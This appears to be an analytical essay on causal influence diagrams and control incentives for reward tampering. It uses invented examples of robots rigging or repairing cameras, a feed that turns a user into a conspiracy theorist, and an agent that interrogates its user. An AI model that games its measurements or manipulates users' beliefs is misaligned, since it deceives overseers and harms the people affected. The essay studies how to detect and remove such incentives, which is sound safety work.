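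The intended range of variation plays the same role for the reward function's input as the list. In the original example, suppose the owner decides that an error between −2 and 0 is normal for her camera. Doing nothing, cleaning the floor and wiping the lens all stay within that range. Taping up the picture moves the error to +6, so it is the only action that counts as tampering. The range classifies all four actions as the owner would want, including the lens wipe, which the test for losses couldn't classify. If she had set the upper limit at +6, taping up the picture would count as normal use, though every arrow in the diagram and every control incentive would be the same.

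## When improving the outcome and changing the measurement are one act

In the smudged-lens example, the owner can set a sensible range for the error because cleaning changes only the floor and taping up a picture changes only the error. In other cases, an agent may improve the measurement itself, or change both the floor and the error with a single action, or the measurement may be part of the outcome it measures. An agent can then have a control incentive on the measurement while doing exactly what the designer wants.

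### Repairing a sensor

Suppose a robot's camera reads two points low (the numbers are again invented). The robot can work, which gives T = 3 and E = −2, or it can work and also repair the camera, which gives T = 3 and E = 0. The reading is 1 if it only works and 3 if it also repairs the camera, so it makes the repair. As with the lens wipe, the whole gain comes from the change in E, so there is a control incentive on E and none on T.

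The owner loses nothing and gains an accurate camera, even though the robot has an incentive on the error and none on the target outcome, a pattern that might suggest it only games its score. The table compares this robot with one whose camera starts out accurate and that can rig the camera while working.

| Options (T, E) | Best option | Utility | Utility if T alone changed | Utility if E alone changed |
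|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work (3, −2); work and repair (3, 0) | Work and repair | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Work (3, 0); work and rig (3, 2) | Work and rig | 5 | 5 | 3 |

Every utility in the lower row is exactly two points higher than the one above it. Adding the same number to every utility never changes what a utility maximiser does, so the two robots face the same decision problem. Repairing counts as repair only because the error ends up at zero, and nothing in the reward marks zero as special. (The same goes for a coding agent that raises its score by fixing a faulty test.)

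The repair shouldn't reassure the owner too much, though. If the camera read two points high, a repair would lower the reading from 5 to 3, and the robot would leave the camera alone. If the robot could overcorrect the low camera to E = +1, it would prefer that to an accurate one. The flag on E therefore seems to be a fair warning, since the robot has a reason to keep raising the error even after the camera is accurate. But the same warning applies to any agent that can affect the error and earns more for a higher reading, and the owner can't tell from it whether the next change will be a repair or a corruption.

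Designers sometimes want to repair a measurement mechanism that consists of people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare samples of an agent's behaviour and an algorithm infers a reward function from their choices. The inference depends on a preference model, an assumption about how people's choices relate to the underlying rewards. The "partial return" model, for example, assumes that people tend to prefer the stretch of behaviour with the higher total reward. If people choose on some other basis, the algorithm may learn the wrong reward function. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) considers influencing people to express preferences that fit the model better, instead of changing the model. This is a repair if it brings the learned reward function closer to what people want without changing what they want. If the agent in training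 influenced its own raters, a diagram would show the same arrow from its decision to their ratings whether it helped them judge well or flattered them.

### An agent that wants better evidence

The robot with the camera wants a high reading, and accuracy is a by-product. In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with a better motive. A "direct learning" agent tries to maximise the intended reward function, which it doesn't know, and it treats data from the user (corrections, for example) as evidence about that function. The data don't enter the reward. Influencing them can only pay off later, by helping the agent to choose better actions:

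A1 → user's data → A2 → S3 → R3.

Every path from the data to a reward passes through one of the agent's own later actions. The agent therefore gains nothing by pushing the user towards an answer that is easy to satisfy, because a false answer would only mislead it. The paper concludes that the agent's only possible instrumental goal for the data is to make them more informative about the intended reward function. This conclusion requires that the data affect the world only through the agent, that they carry no information about how the state will change, and that rewards don't depend on them.

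In the grid of rocks and diamonds, a direct learning agent that knows it can trust the user's update visits the user as soon as possible and then collects the right objects. If the grid also contained a source that the agent knew was untrustworthy, the agent would not use that source to update its estimate.

By the path rule, the graph admits a control incentive on the user's data. Everitt and colleagues say that such goals "will often be desirable", since the agent is trying to learn more about its task, but they warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate the user.

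An invented example shows that very different methods of influencing the data can give the same control incentive. A user wants either diamonds or rocks, with equal probability, and the agent earns +1 for bringing the right kind and −1 for the wrong kind. A casual question gets a correct answer 75% of the time, so acting on the answer has an expected reward of 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The agent could instead show the user pictures of both objects, or lock the door and repeat the question for six hours. Suppose both methods guarantee a correct answer, raising the expected reward to 1. If only the answer then became as unreliable as a casual one, the expected reward would fall to 0.5 under both methods. The control incentive on the data is therefore the same size for both, and both make the data a better guide to what the user wants.

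The interrogation is therefore a repair in the sense used here, even though nobody wants it. It harms the user but leaves the measurement working well. An agent that maximised everything the user cared about would count those six hours as a harm. But the tampering paper models a single intended task, and a reward function for collecting diamonds may not account for locked doors.

Direct learning also depends heavily on how the agent interprets its evidence. It needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each piece of data under each possible intended reward function. The designer has to specify this function, because the agent never observes the intended reward and so can't learn it from experience. One proposal is to assume that the user acts more or less rationally in pursuing the task, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this assumption doesn't describe data the agent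 has tampered with. If the likelihood function is wrong, the agent may also judge a genuine correction to be uninformative and ignore it. The agent therefore seeks whatever its model treats as better evidence, which may not actually be better.

### One action with two effects

The repair in the camera example does not change the floor, but many useful actions change both the outcome (T) and the error (E), and the agent can't separate the two effects. Suppose a robot with an accurate camera can idle (T = 0, E = 0) or work (T = 3, E = 0). It can also use a glossy floor polish, which lifts more dirt than water does (T = 4), but the camera registers some of the shine as cleanliness (E = 1). The robot uses the polish because it gives the highest reading, 5. This is also the best option for the owner, who gets a cleaner floor and a slightly inflated score.

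Suppose the robot instead has a cheap polish that seals some of the dirt under an even shinier coat, with T = 2 and E = 2. The reading is 4, which still beats the 3 for ordinary work, so the robot uses this polish too, leaving the owner with a dirtier floor than ordinary work would.

| Polish (T, E) | Reading | Utility if T alone changed | Utility if E alone changed | Incentive on T | Incentive on E | T compared with ordinary work |
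|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good polish (4, 1) | 5 | 1 (idle), 4 (work) | 4 (idle or work) | Yes | Yes | +1 |
| Cheap polish (2, 2) | 4 | 2 (idle), 5 (work) | 2 (idle or work) | Yes | Yes | −1 |

Both bottles have the same graph and the same flags. The size of the incentive on E doesn't help either. A third polish with T = 4 and E = 2 would give a reading of 6, and returning its error to zero would lower utility by 2, the same drop as for the cheap polish.

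A limit on the error works no better. If the owner tolerates an error of at most 1, she permits the good polish and forbids the cheap one, but she also forbids the third polish, which cleans the floor as well as the good one. If she reacts to the flag by ruling out every option that affects the error, or by removing the robot's incentive on E, the robot does ordinary work. The floor is then one point less clean than the good polish would have left it, or one point cleaner than the cheap one would have, depending on which is in the bottle.

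We can separate the two bottles by asking whether the robot would still use the polish if the error were the same whatever it did. With the error fixed at 1, the good polish gives 5 and ordinary work gives 4, so the robot would still use the good polish. With the error fixed at 2, the cheap polish gives 4 and ordinary work gives 5, so the robot would not use the cheap polish. It therefore uses the cheap polish only because of the polish's effect on the camera. This test is close to the definition of intention in *The Reasons that Agents Act*.

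Asking about the robot's reasons has two drawbacks. It requires knowing how clean each option leaves the floor, which the graph doesn't show. It also gives an awkward answer about the camera repair. If the error were held constant, the robot would be indifferent between working with and without the repair, so the effect on the error is its only reason to make the repair, as it is for using the cheap polish.

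### Teaching to the test

In *Defining AI wireheading*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong discusses teachers who drill students in the skills a test requires and have them memorise certain facts. He counts this as a case of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes a worse guide once people aim at it. But he says that in typical schools it isn't wireheading, his term for taking control of the measuring system instead of pursuing the goal. Teachers would do this kind of drilling anyway, and students learn something from it.

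Drilling raises what the students know (T), and may also raise the gap between their marks and what they know (E), because the drills cover only what the test covers. A school that adds a few drills to a good course resembles the robot with the good polish, while a school whose drills push out everything else is closer to the robot with the cheap polish. The school's diagram has the same arrows in both cases.

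Armstrong also criticizes definitions that depend on one specific causal diagram. Under one such definition, an agent wireheads if it changes the measured value without changing the thing being measured. He thinks this is correct but misses other cases. It also seems too broad, since the camera repair changes the reading but not the floor. Under his own definition, an agent wireheads if, instead of moving towards a goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is meant to measure the goal and the channel fails to measure it afterwards. This correctly excludes the repair, because the camera works afterwards. It is less clear whether the definition covers the cheap polish, which brings the owner closer to a clean floor than idling would, but not as close as ordinary work would.

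Deciding what counts as "narrow" also takes judgement. Armstrong imagines an AI system that is rewarded for increasing air pressure. If it builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air, it is wireheading. If it fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, it has done something terrible, but on the scale of its intended goal, so he doesn't think this is clearly wireheading. The domes could also grow and merge until one covered the planet, so there must be ambiguous cases in between. A commenter objected that no reasonably simple objective would lead an agent to build medium-sized domes. That may be true, and it would make borderline cases rare, but someone still has to say what the goal was. Armstrong writes that wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder", because if the designer really wanted only a high score, an agent that seized the scoring system would be doing what the designer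 wanted.

### When the reading is part of the outcome

The air under a small dome is part of the atmosphere, so raising its pressure also raises the atmosphere's true average pressure by a tiny amount. The overlap between measurement and outcome is much larger when the measurement is a user's approval. The designer of an AI assistant may use satisfaction ratings to judge the assistant, but satisfied users are also part of what the designer wants. An assistant can earn approval by explaining something the user had misunderstood or by playing on the user's fears. Both change the user's mind, which then produces the rating. This is hard to write as M = T + E, because that requires a target outcome separate from the user's opinion of it.

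*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) extends the Markov decision process to cover such cases. A person's reward function depends on their "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the AI system's actions can change that state. The main example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his natural state, Bob assigns a reward of −100 to being shown conspiracy theories and 10 to being left alone. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he assigns 100 to being shown them and −100 to being left alone.

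Suppose the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, over three steps. Leaving him alone gives 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories every time gives −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because only the first rating comes from the original Bob. The system therefore turns him into a conspiracy theorist. If it took the same actions but Bob's cognitive state stayed natural, the total would be −300, so there is a control incentive on his cognitive state. So far, the rule seems to identify exactly the manipulation we would worry about.

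Carroll and colleagues then give another example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once a workout has energised her, she rates it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her in future even when she is tired and doesn't want it. The states, actions, transitions and rewards are identical to Bob's, so the control incentive on Diana's cognitive state is identical too. But many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone. If they are right about both, no rule based only on the mathematical structure can give the right answer in both cases.

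This case differs somewhat from that of the two polishes, where anyone who can find out the values of T can settle the matter. Here we already know everything in the formal model, including how each version of Bob and Diana rates every action, but which version should count is still an open question. One could object that the model leaves out something relevant, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues accept that the result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they think that including everything relevant would be very difficult in practice. They also note that the verdict on Diana can be disputed, since she might rightly resent a trainer that overrides what she wants now.

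The paper compares eight objectives that an AI system could pursue when a person's preferences change, such as satisfying their initial preferences, their final ones or those they hold at each moment. Each objective either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious one permits a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. In the examples of Bob and Diana, only doing nothing meets this condition, which keeps Bob safe but leaves Diana on the couch.

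An AI system may be unable to avoid influencing people's preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that AI systems inevitably help form those preferences, and that asking people what they prefer can change the answer. People judge a medical treatment more favourably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear its mortality rate, although the probabilities are the same. Even an assistant that is only trying to find out what its user thinks has to choose a wording. Kanwal and Tran don't regard influence as bad in itself, and they mention moral education and efforts to reduce smoking as deliberate attempts to shape what people want. They propose governing the influence, with limits on manipulation, so that people's values develop on a sound factual basis and in ways those people would endorse on reflection.

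Other writers look for the difference in how the change came about. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) points out that a user who has gradually handed over her judgement to an AI system may be entirely satisfied, so her satisfaction is not evidence that her decisions are her own. It asks whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were hers and whether she could have disagreed. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts rhetoric, which aims to convince an audience for a given purpose, with Socratic discussion, which it considers the only general model for changing someone's view while preserving their autonomy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should follow the standards that suit its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. On that view, a personal trainer is allowed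 to push people in ways that a news feed is not.

These criteria seem more promising to me than any comparison of ratings, but applying any of them requires judging the path from the system's action to the user's change of mind. A control incentive shows only that this path affects the system's reward.

### Finding a goal and judging it

Defenders of the rule can reply that it was only meant to predict behaviour, and that a prediction can be correct whether or not anybody likes the behaviour. Everitt and colleagues call the incentive "instrumental" because control of the variable is a tool for gaining utility, and people often use tools for good purposes. Carey and colleagues begin their paper with a chess player's incentive to capture the opponent's queen and a pilot's incentive to move to a safe altitude. They want to predict an agent's behaviour, imperfectly, by assuming that it is smart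 enough to do what helps it reach its goals. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* similarly says that incentives should be "predictive of agent behavior".

By this standard, the rule does well on the examples in this section. The robot with the faulty camera does have an instrumental reason to change the error, and the feed and the trainer do gain from changing the person's mind. In every example, a path leads from the decision through the measurement to the utility, so none of them casts doubt on the rule's strongest use, which is to rule out an incentive when no such path exists.

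The defence is weaker when someone uses a path to support a claim about tampering, because the path shows only that there may be influence, not that the influence is inappropriate. Readers of the tampering paper have to judge that themselves, and they usually do so without noticing because nobody would disagree about the paper's examples.

The judgement matters in practice because designers usually respond to an unwanted incentive by redesigning the system to remove it. That is a reasonable precaution for a news feed with an incentive to change its users' opinions. But as Carroll and colleagues point out, influence may be the main value of an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot. If a designer found that a tutoring system had a control incentive on a student's beliefs and removed it, the system would no longer have an incentive to teach.

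## How the choice of variables fixes the answer

Every control incentive on the measurement error so far has depended on the diagram including a node for that error. Another designer could model the same robot without that node and still predict its rewards and behaviour correctly. She would then find no control incentive on the error, even if the robot constantly tampered with its camera.

### Three drawings of one robot

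The robot's choice to idle (T = 0, E = 0), work (T = 3, E = 0) or rig the camera (T = 0, E = 5) can be drawn in three ways. The first drawing is the usual one, with separate nodes for T and E. The second merges them into a single state S, whose possible values are those three pairs, and the reading M is the sum of the pair. The third keeps the floor node T but replaces the error node E with an arrow straight from the decision to M, and the formula for M adds five points whenever the robot rigs the camera.

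For comparison, the last column of the table shows the robot that can work thoroughly (T = 5, E = 0) instead of rigging. Its rewards are also 0, 3 and 5. The table omits the utility node, which has a control incentive in every drawing.

| Drawing | Paths to the reading | Rewards (idle, work, rig) | Best option | Incentives of the robot that rigs | Incentives of the robot that works thoroughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
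| T and E separate | D → T → M and D → E → M | 0, 3, 5 | Rig | T, E, M | T, M |
| T and E merged into S | D → S → M | 0, 3, 5 | Rig | S, M | S, M |
| E absorbed into an arrow | D → T → M and D → M | 0, 3, 5 | Rig | T, M | T, M |

Only the first drawing separates the two robots. In the third, the robot that rigs its camera has incentives on the floor and the score, which could also describe a good cleaner. A suspicious reader might ask why an arrow runs from the decision to the reading without passing through the floor, but applying the path rule wouldn't prompt that question, because the rule tests nodes, not arrows. Replacing the control incentive with intention doesn't help either, because *The Reasons that Agents Act* defines intention only over the variables in the model.

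The merged drawing can also hide the absence of an incentive. Suppose the camera is sealed so that the robot can't affect it, but the morning light sometimes adds a point to the score. With separate nodes, no arrow runs from D to E, so the path rule shows that the robot has no incentive on the error. If the designer merges T and E, the path D → S → M → U covers both, and she can no longer use the graph to rule out an incentive on the error.

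Merging can also hide incentives that appear when the nodes are separate. Suppose a matt cleaner removes three points of dirt but dulls the camera image by three points, so that T = 3 and E = −3. If the robot can only idle or use this cleaner, the reading is 0 either way, and the merged drawing has no control incentive on S. With separate nodes, there are control incentives on both T and E, because changing either one alone would change the reading.

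Diagrams that merge variables are common, since a Markov decision process has one node for the whole state at each step. *MONA* (2025) applies the path rule to such a diagram to analyse a training method meant to prevent multi-step reward hacks. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the graph admits a control incentive on the states and rewards at the current step and every later one. With the new method, it admits one only on the current state and rewards. This shows how far ahead the agent has a reason to plan, which is the paper's question. But a robot's owner couldn't use the diagram to tell whether the agent influences the current state through the floor or the lens, because one node contains both.

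### When a designer can leave a node out

The simplest nodes to remove are non-utility nodes with no directed path to a utility node. *Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) points out that deleting all of them leaves the expected utility of every policy unchanged. For example, if scratches on the floor don't affect the robot's score, they can be left out of a diagram used only to predict rewards, even though the owner may mind them.

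A designer can also absorb a node that does affect utility. She substitutes its formula into the formula of each node it points to, and draws arrows from its causes directly to those nodes. In the rigging example, write e(D) for the error that each decision produces, which is 5 for rigging and 0 otherwise. Then

M = T + E becomes M = T + e(D).

If the error is partly random, she averages over its possible values:

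P(M | T, D) = Σ P(M | T, E) × P(E | D), summing over E.

The reading still has the same distribution for each decision, so each policy's expected utility is unchanged. This works for a chance node that no decision observes and that points to only one other node. She can also do the reverse and insert a new node in the middle of any arrow. The number of nodes on a path therefore depends on how much detail she chooses to show, not on the robot.

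Removing a node that feeds several others takes more care. If the node has no randomness of its own, the designer can copy its formula into each of them. If it does have randomness, the copies must share the same random outcome. In an invented example, a lamp throws glare on both of a robot's cameras or on neither, with equal probability. The robot can run a check that gives a reward of 1 if the cameras agree and −1 if they disagree, or skip it for a certain reward of 0.5. The cameras always agree, so the robot runs the check and gets 1. If the designer removes the lamp and gives each camera an independent 50% chance of glare, the cameras in the model agree only half the time. The check's average reward is then 0, and the model wrongly predicts that the robot will skip it.

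This mistake is easy to make because Everitt and colleagues define their models so that the random influences on different nodes are independent. If two cameras share a random influence, the model must include a node for it or connect the cameras in some other way.

*Intelligent Probabilistic Inference* (2013) proves that a designer can correctly remove any node from an influence diagram by first using Bayes' theorem to reverse its arrows to its successors, one at a time. Similarly, the method in *From Influence Diagrams to Junction Trees* (2013) connects all of a variable's neighbours to each other before deleting it. For the two cameras, the result is an arrow from the first to the second, since glare on one means glare on the other.

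The new arrow represents the probabilities correctly, but it isn't causal, because wiping the glare off the first camera wouldn't remove it from the second. If the robot could wipe the first camera, the diagram would contain a path from the robot's decision through the first camera to the second and on to the reward. Under the path rule, the graph would then admit a control incentive on the second camera, even though the robot can't touch it. A diagram can therefore preserve the expected utility of every policy and still be unsuitable for finding incentives, because the path rule needs arrows that represent causes.

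### Splitting the error

Splitting nodes sometimes reveals what merging them hides. In the original example with the smudged lens, node E combined the effects of the smudge and of a picture taped over the lens. We can give each effect its own node.

| Decision | Target outcome | Effect of the smudge | Effect of the picture | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Clean the floor | 8 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
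| Wipe the lens | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Tape a picture over part of the lens | 3 | −2 | +8 | 9 |

With a single error node, the graph was the same for a robot with a picture and a robot without one, because both can wipe the lens. The new nodes distinguish the two. For the robot without a picture, the owner can leave out the arrow from the decision to the picture, and the path rule then shows that the robot has no incentive on the picture node. The robot with a picture does have an incentive on that node, because changing only that node to its value under "do nothing" would lower the reading from 9 to 1.

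The success is limited. If the robot with the picture has one more option, scrubbing the floor and wiping the lens, with T = 10 and no error, it chooses that option because a reading of 10 beats 9. It still has a control incentive on the picture, since adding the picture's effect would raise the reading to 18, even though the robot cleans the floor and does not put up the picture. The node also works only because the owner already knew that the picture was a way to cheat. If a technician had the robot hold a calibration card in front of the lens to correct the camera's colours, an "object in front of the lens" node would record a repair.

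### A picture in front of the camera

In the tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues must choose variables when they define tampering with the input to a reward function. They could describe how the camera image depends on the full state of the world or only on the features that matter for the task, and they choose the task features.

Suppose an agent holds a picture of a clean floor in front of its camera. The camera still shows whatever is in front of it, so the relation between the full state and the image has not changed. But the relation between the dirt on the floor and the image no longer holds, because the image would now look clean however dirty the floor was.

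These two descriptions lead to different diagrams. If the state contains only the task features, the picture changes a separate variable L (the relation between those features and the image), and the path for tampering is A1 → L2 → O2 → R2. If the state contains everything, it includes the position of the picture as well as the position of the dirt, and tampering and honest cleaning both follow the path A1 → S2 → O2 → R2. The agent gets the same image and the same reward in both diagrams.

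The paper's remarks on what counts as a state allow both. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the authors suggest the position of dirt and obstacles. For an agent that acts in the wider world, they suggest the state might be the entire universe as physics describes it. With a state that large, the agent has no relation left to tamper with, because the laws of optics stay the same whatever it holds up.

Everitt and colleagues also suggest, somewhat loosely, defining the relation they care about as the effect that changing a task feature a moment earlier would have on the input to the reward function. An engineer could test this by scattering crumbs on the floor and checking whether the image changes. It doesn't change if there is a picture in front of the lens, but nor does it change when the robot turns its camera towards the door, so they need their intended range of variation as well. Somebody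 also has to decide that crumbs are a task feature and the position of the picture is not. That seems easy for a cleaning robot, but in a photo studio the picture might be the thing the robot is meant to handle.

### What makes a good variable

People who study what caused a particular event ran into a similar difficulty. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it, though Billy's would have done so a moment later. If a model has only three variables (Suzy throws, Billy throws, the bottle shatters), the two throws play identical roles, and the definition of causation that the paper uses counts both as causes. If the model also has variables for whose rock hits the intact bottle, then of the two throws, only Suzy's counts as a cause.

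They draw the general lesson that arguing that one event and not another was the cause requires a model with a variable that takes different values in the two cases. In a murder trial, this might be the side on which the bullet entered the body. For the robots, it is the error node. Rigging and thorough work both give a reading of 5, so if the model has only the decision, the reading and the utility, no variable between the decision and the reward distinguishes them. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) similarly describes the choice of variables as determining the "language" of the discussion.

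Halpern and Hitchcock don't think there is a uniquely correct set of variables, but they give reasons for criticising bad ones. One reason is that a model should allow separate interventions on things that can vary separately. Their example of a mistake is a variable that is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does, since both rocks could hit, or neither. The merged state S has the same defect. Its three values are a dirty floor with an honest camera, a cleaner floor with an honest camera, and a dirty floor with a rigged camera. We therefore can't use it to ask what would happen if the floor were clean and the camera rigged, although an engineer could easily arrange this. That is a good reason to prefer separate nodes for T and E.

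Variables can also be too closely related. Halpern and Hitchcock's example is "Martha says hello" and "Martha says hello loudly". No intervention could make the second true and the first false, so they shouldn't be separate variables in one causal model. The measurement error comes close to breaking this rule. If E means "the reading minus the target outcome", then fixing T and M also fixes E by arithmetic, so nobody could set T = 3, E = 0 and M = 9. But an intruder could do something very like this by overwriting the score with a 9 while the lens was clean.

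The running example avoids the problem if E is the number of points that the lens adds or subtracts, because an engineer can change the lens without touching the floor or the stored score. This isn't possible with an approval rating when users' satisfaction is itself part of what the designer wants.

Dong (2022), in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, gives a medical example that bears directly on adding T and E together: a hypothetical trial of the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease. Total cholesterol has two main components, one that protects against heart disease and one that promotes it, so two patients with the same total may face very different risks. The instruction "lower the patient's total cholesterol" is therefore ambiguous, and a trial that followed it wouldn't reveal a single effect. *But where do the variables of my causal model come from* states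 the general criterion that a variable is a good choice if its effect is the same across all the lower-level ways of producing a given value.

The sum T + E does well on this criterion if we want to predict the robot's reward, since a sum of 5 earns 5 whether it comes from thorough work or a rigged camera. But if the owner is allergic to dust and wants to predict how often she will sneeze, the sum is as unhelpful as total cholesterol, because a 5 can mean a clean floor or, if the camera is rigged, a filthy one. Dong stresses that whether an intervention is well defined depends on the effect of interest. The robot's behaviour depends only on the sum, so a designer who wants to predict behaviour has no reason to split it, but the owner does, because her sneezing depends on how much of the sum comes from thorough work.

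Engineering can settle some of these choices. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, but say that these often follow directly from how designers build an agent and its objective. The person who wrote the robot's reward code knows which file it reads and which program writes that file. She can lock, replace or inspect the camera, the cable and the code separately, which is a good reason to give each its own node. But an agent that holds a picture in front of the lens leaves all of these parts intact and exploits the space between the floor and the camera, which isn't on any parts list.

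Designers may also draw the wrong diagram because of the data they have. Rice (2024), in *A Model-Based Approach to the Problem of Variable Choice*, argues that scientists can justify their variables by citing the limits of their measurements, data and modelling techniques. That is sensible for many purposes, but a robot's owner usually has a complete log of the scores and no separate record of how clean the floor was, since she would otherwise have used that record as the reward. Her data therefore best support the diagram D → M → U, which omits both the target outcome and the error.

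### Domes around barometers

In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong tries to keep his definition of wireheading from depending on one diagram by leaving the narrow measurement channel unspecified. Anything much smaller than the thing it measures can count as the channel. The definition therefore covers the reward counter, the wire that feeds it, the people who decide what goes on the wire, and the barometers.

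The example of pressurised domes that grow from covering single barometers to covering the whole planet shows how much depends on what "narrow" means. Suppose, for illustration, that the pressure rises by 10 units under the domes and stays the same outside, and that the domes always cover every barometer.

| Share of the atmosphere under domes | Rise in true average pressure (T) | Rise in the barometer reading (M) | Error (E) |
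|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| All | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The agent has fooled the instruments in the top row of the table, while in the bottom row it has raised the pressure of the whole atmosphere, as its goal required. The error falls steadily between those rows, and no row marks where the first case becomes the second. A diagram with nodes for T and E has the same arrows for every row, so the path rule doesn't separate the two cases either.

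The commenter who doubted that any simple objective leads to medium-sized domes reasoned that small changes in an agent's objective can produce sudden jumps in its best policy.

We can check this with a small calculation. Suppose the agent gives weight w to the true rise in pressure and 1 − w to the barometer reading, and building domes costs 4 units for the whole atmosphere, or proportionally less for part of it. If the domes cover a share x of the atmosphere, its utility is

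10wx + 10(1 − w) − 4x.

The agent gains from making the domes larger if 10w is more than 4, and loses if 10w is less than 4. It therefore builds the smallest possible domes when w is below 0.4 and covers the planet when w is above 0.4. Medium-sized domes are never better than both extremes, as the commenter predicted.

But the result depends on how the cost grows. Suppose each extra piece of dome is harder to build than the last, so that the cost is 5x² instead of 4x. The objective is about as simple as before, but the best share is now x = w. An agent that gives equal weight to the atmosphere and the barometers would therefore put half the atmosphere under domes. The commenter's reply may hold for many objectives, but it doesn't guarantee that borderline cases are rare.

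Whether a channel is narrow also depends on how much else the score is supposed to measure. Armstrong thinks the boat that circles in a lagoon probably isn't wireheading, because the game world is small and hitting targets is most of what there is to do in it. If the boat made the same movements in a corner of a much richer game, such as the city-building game SimCity, he would find it more natural to call that wireheading, because the score there is meant to reflect taxes, population and many other things. The definition therefore no longer requires a particular diagram, but it still requires a description of the goal.

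### Relative to a model, but not arbitrary

Whether an analysis finds an incentive on the error depends on the model, as the three drawings show. It doesn't follow that every drawing is equally good for every question, so a designer doesn't seem free to choose her variables just to get the answer she likes.

Halpern and Hitchcock make the same distinction about causation. They accept that "causality is relative to a model" and that the choice of variables is partly subjective. But once the modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines the equations that connect them. A designer can leave out the error node, but if taping up a picture raises the score, she can't decide that it lowers it. If the robot can reach the lens, a diagram with an error node but no arrow from the decision to it is false.

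Correct drawings also agree more than they seem to. All three drawings of the rigging robot have a control incentive on M, and both drawings that contain T have one on T. Removing a node doesn't change the nested counterfactuals for the remaining nodes, as long as the designer absorbs it properly. A coarser graph may fail to rule out an incentive that a finer one rules out, but once the numbers are available, the two agree about every variable they share and differ only in which variables we can ask about.

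Halpern and Hitchcock suggest a related check for causal claims in court. If a lawyer's claim keeps switching between true and false as someone adds variables to the model, the other side has good grounds to object. If the answer settles and no further detail changes it, that is a strong reason to accept the simpler model. The incentive on the reading passes this check because it remains under every refinement of the model. But the honest robot had the same incentive, so passing the check does not show that a robot would corrupt the reading.

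Philosophers disagree about whether relativity to a model is a defect. According to *Variable relativity of causation is good* (2022), the philosopher James Woodward first defined causes relative to a chosen set of variables, then removed this feature from his most general definition. The paper suggests that few people objected because the change seemed to save the intuition that causal relations are objective. It favours keeping the relativity, and emphasises that this theory of causation is supposed to help people reason about how to manipulate things. The error node is also better understood by considering what the diagram is for. The owner wants to know whether she has to worry about her camera, and a diagram without the camera is poorly suited to that question, however accurately it predicts the score.

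*Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation* (2014) calls the choice of variables a powerful modelling tool but warns that it can be abused. A company selling the rigging robot, for example, could benefit from publishing the third drawing and truthfully reporting that its analysis found control incentives only on the floor, the score and the reward. An auditor could object without disputing any number in the diagram. She could ask which node between the decision and the reading would have a different value if the robot had earned its 5 by scrubbing. The company would have to point to the floor, which is at 0 when the robot rigs the reading and 5 when it scrubs. She could then ask how a floor at 0 produced a score of 5, and the only answer in the diagram is the unlabelled arrow from the decision to the reading.

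## Removing the incentive on a chosen variable

A designer who finds an unwanted control incentive on a variable can change what the agent is rewarded for, so that the path through that variable no longer reaches the utility. Researchers have proposed versions of this remedy for news feeds, reward tampering and shutdown instructions. The designer first has to decide which variable to protect, and she can't learn that from the control incentive.

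### Clicks from a user who hasn't changed

The click-maximising recommender has a control incentive on users' opinions. A designer can do little to stop posts from influencing opinions, but she can change the objective. Carey and colleagues propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a model predicts from the user's original opinions. The new diagram still has an arrow from the posts to the influenced opinions, but no path leads from those opinions to the utility. The system therefore has no control incentive on opinions under the path rule, but it keeps the intended incentive on predicted clicks.

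Suppose, as before, that a selection of polarising posts earns 10 clicks but would earn only 7 if the user's opinions stayed the same. A mixture of posts would earn 8 clicks without changing the user's opinions. The original system shows the polarising posts because they earn more clicks. The redesigned system scores them at 7, so it shows the mixture. It would also drop posts that earned the extra clicks by making the user a keen gardener.

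The click predictions must not include the effect of changed opinions. A model trained on ordinary browsing logs might learn that people click on a fifth outraged post because they have already read four. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it on its own. Carey's thesis instead uses the clicks a user would give after seeing "inert" posts that don't change their preferences. Nobody can observe those clicks from a user who has seen other posts, or work them out from experiments without further assumptions. Carey mentions one workable set of assumptions, under which a model infers users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour.

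### Choosing a delicate variable

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt generalise this redesign in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). They divide the state of the world into a "robust" part, which the agent may influence to earn reward, and a "delicate" part, which it shouldn't use as a means to an end. The approach is meant for delicate variables that an agent could manipulate and that a designer would struggle to write good rewards for, because good and bad outcomes are hard to specify. In a recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate and loyalty to the platform as robust, because they think a platform may fairly earn loyalty through good service.

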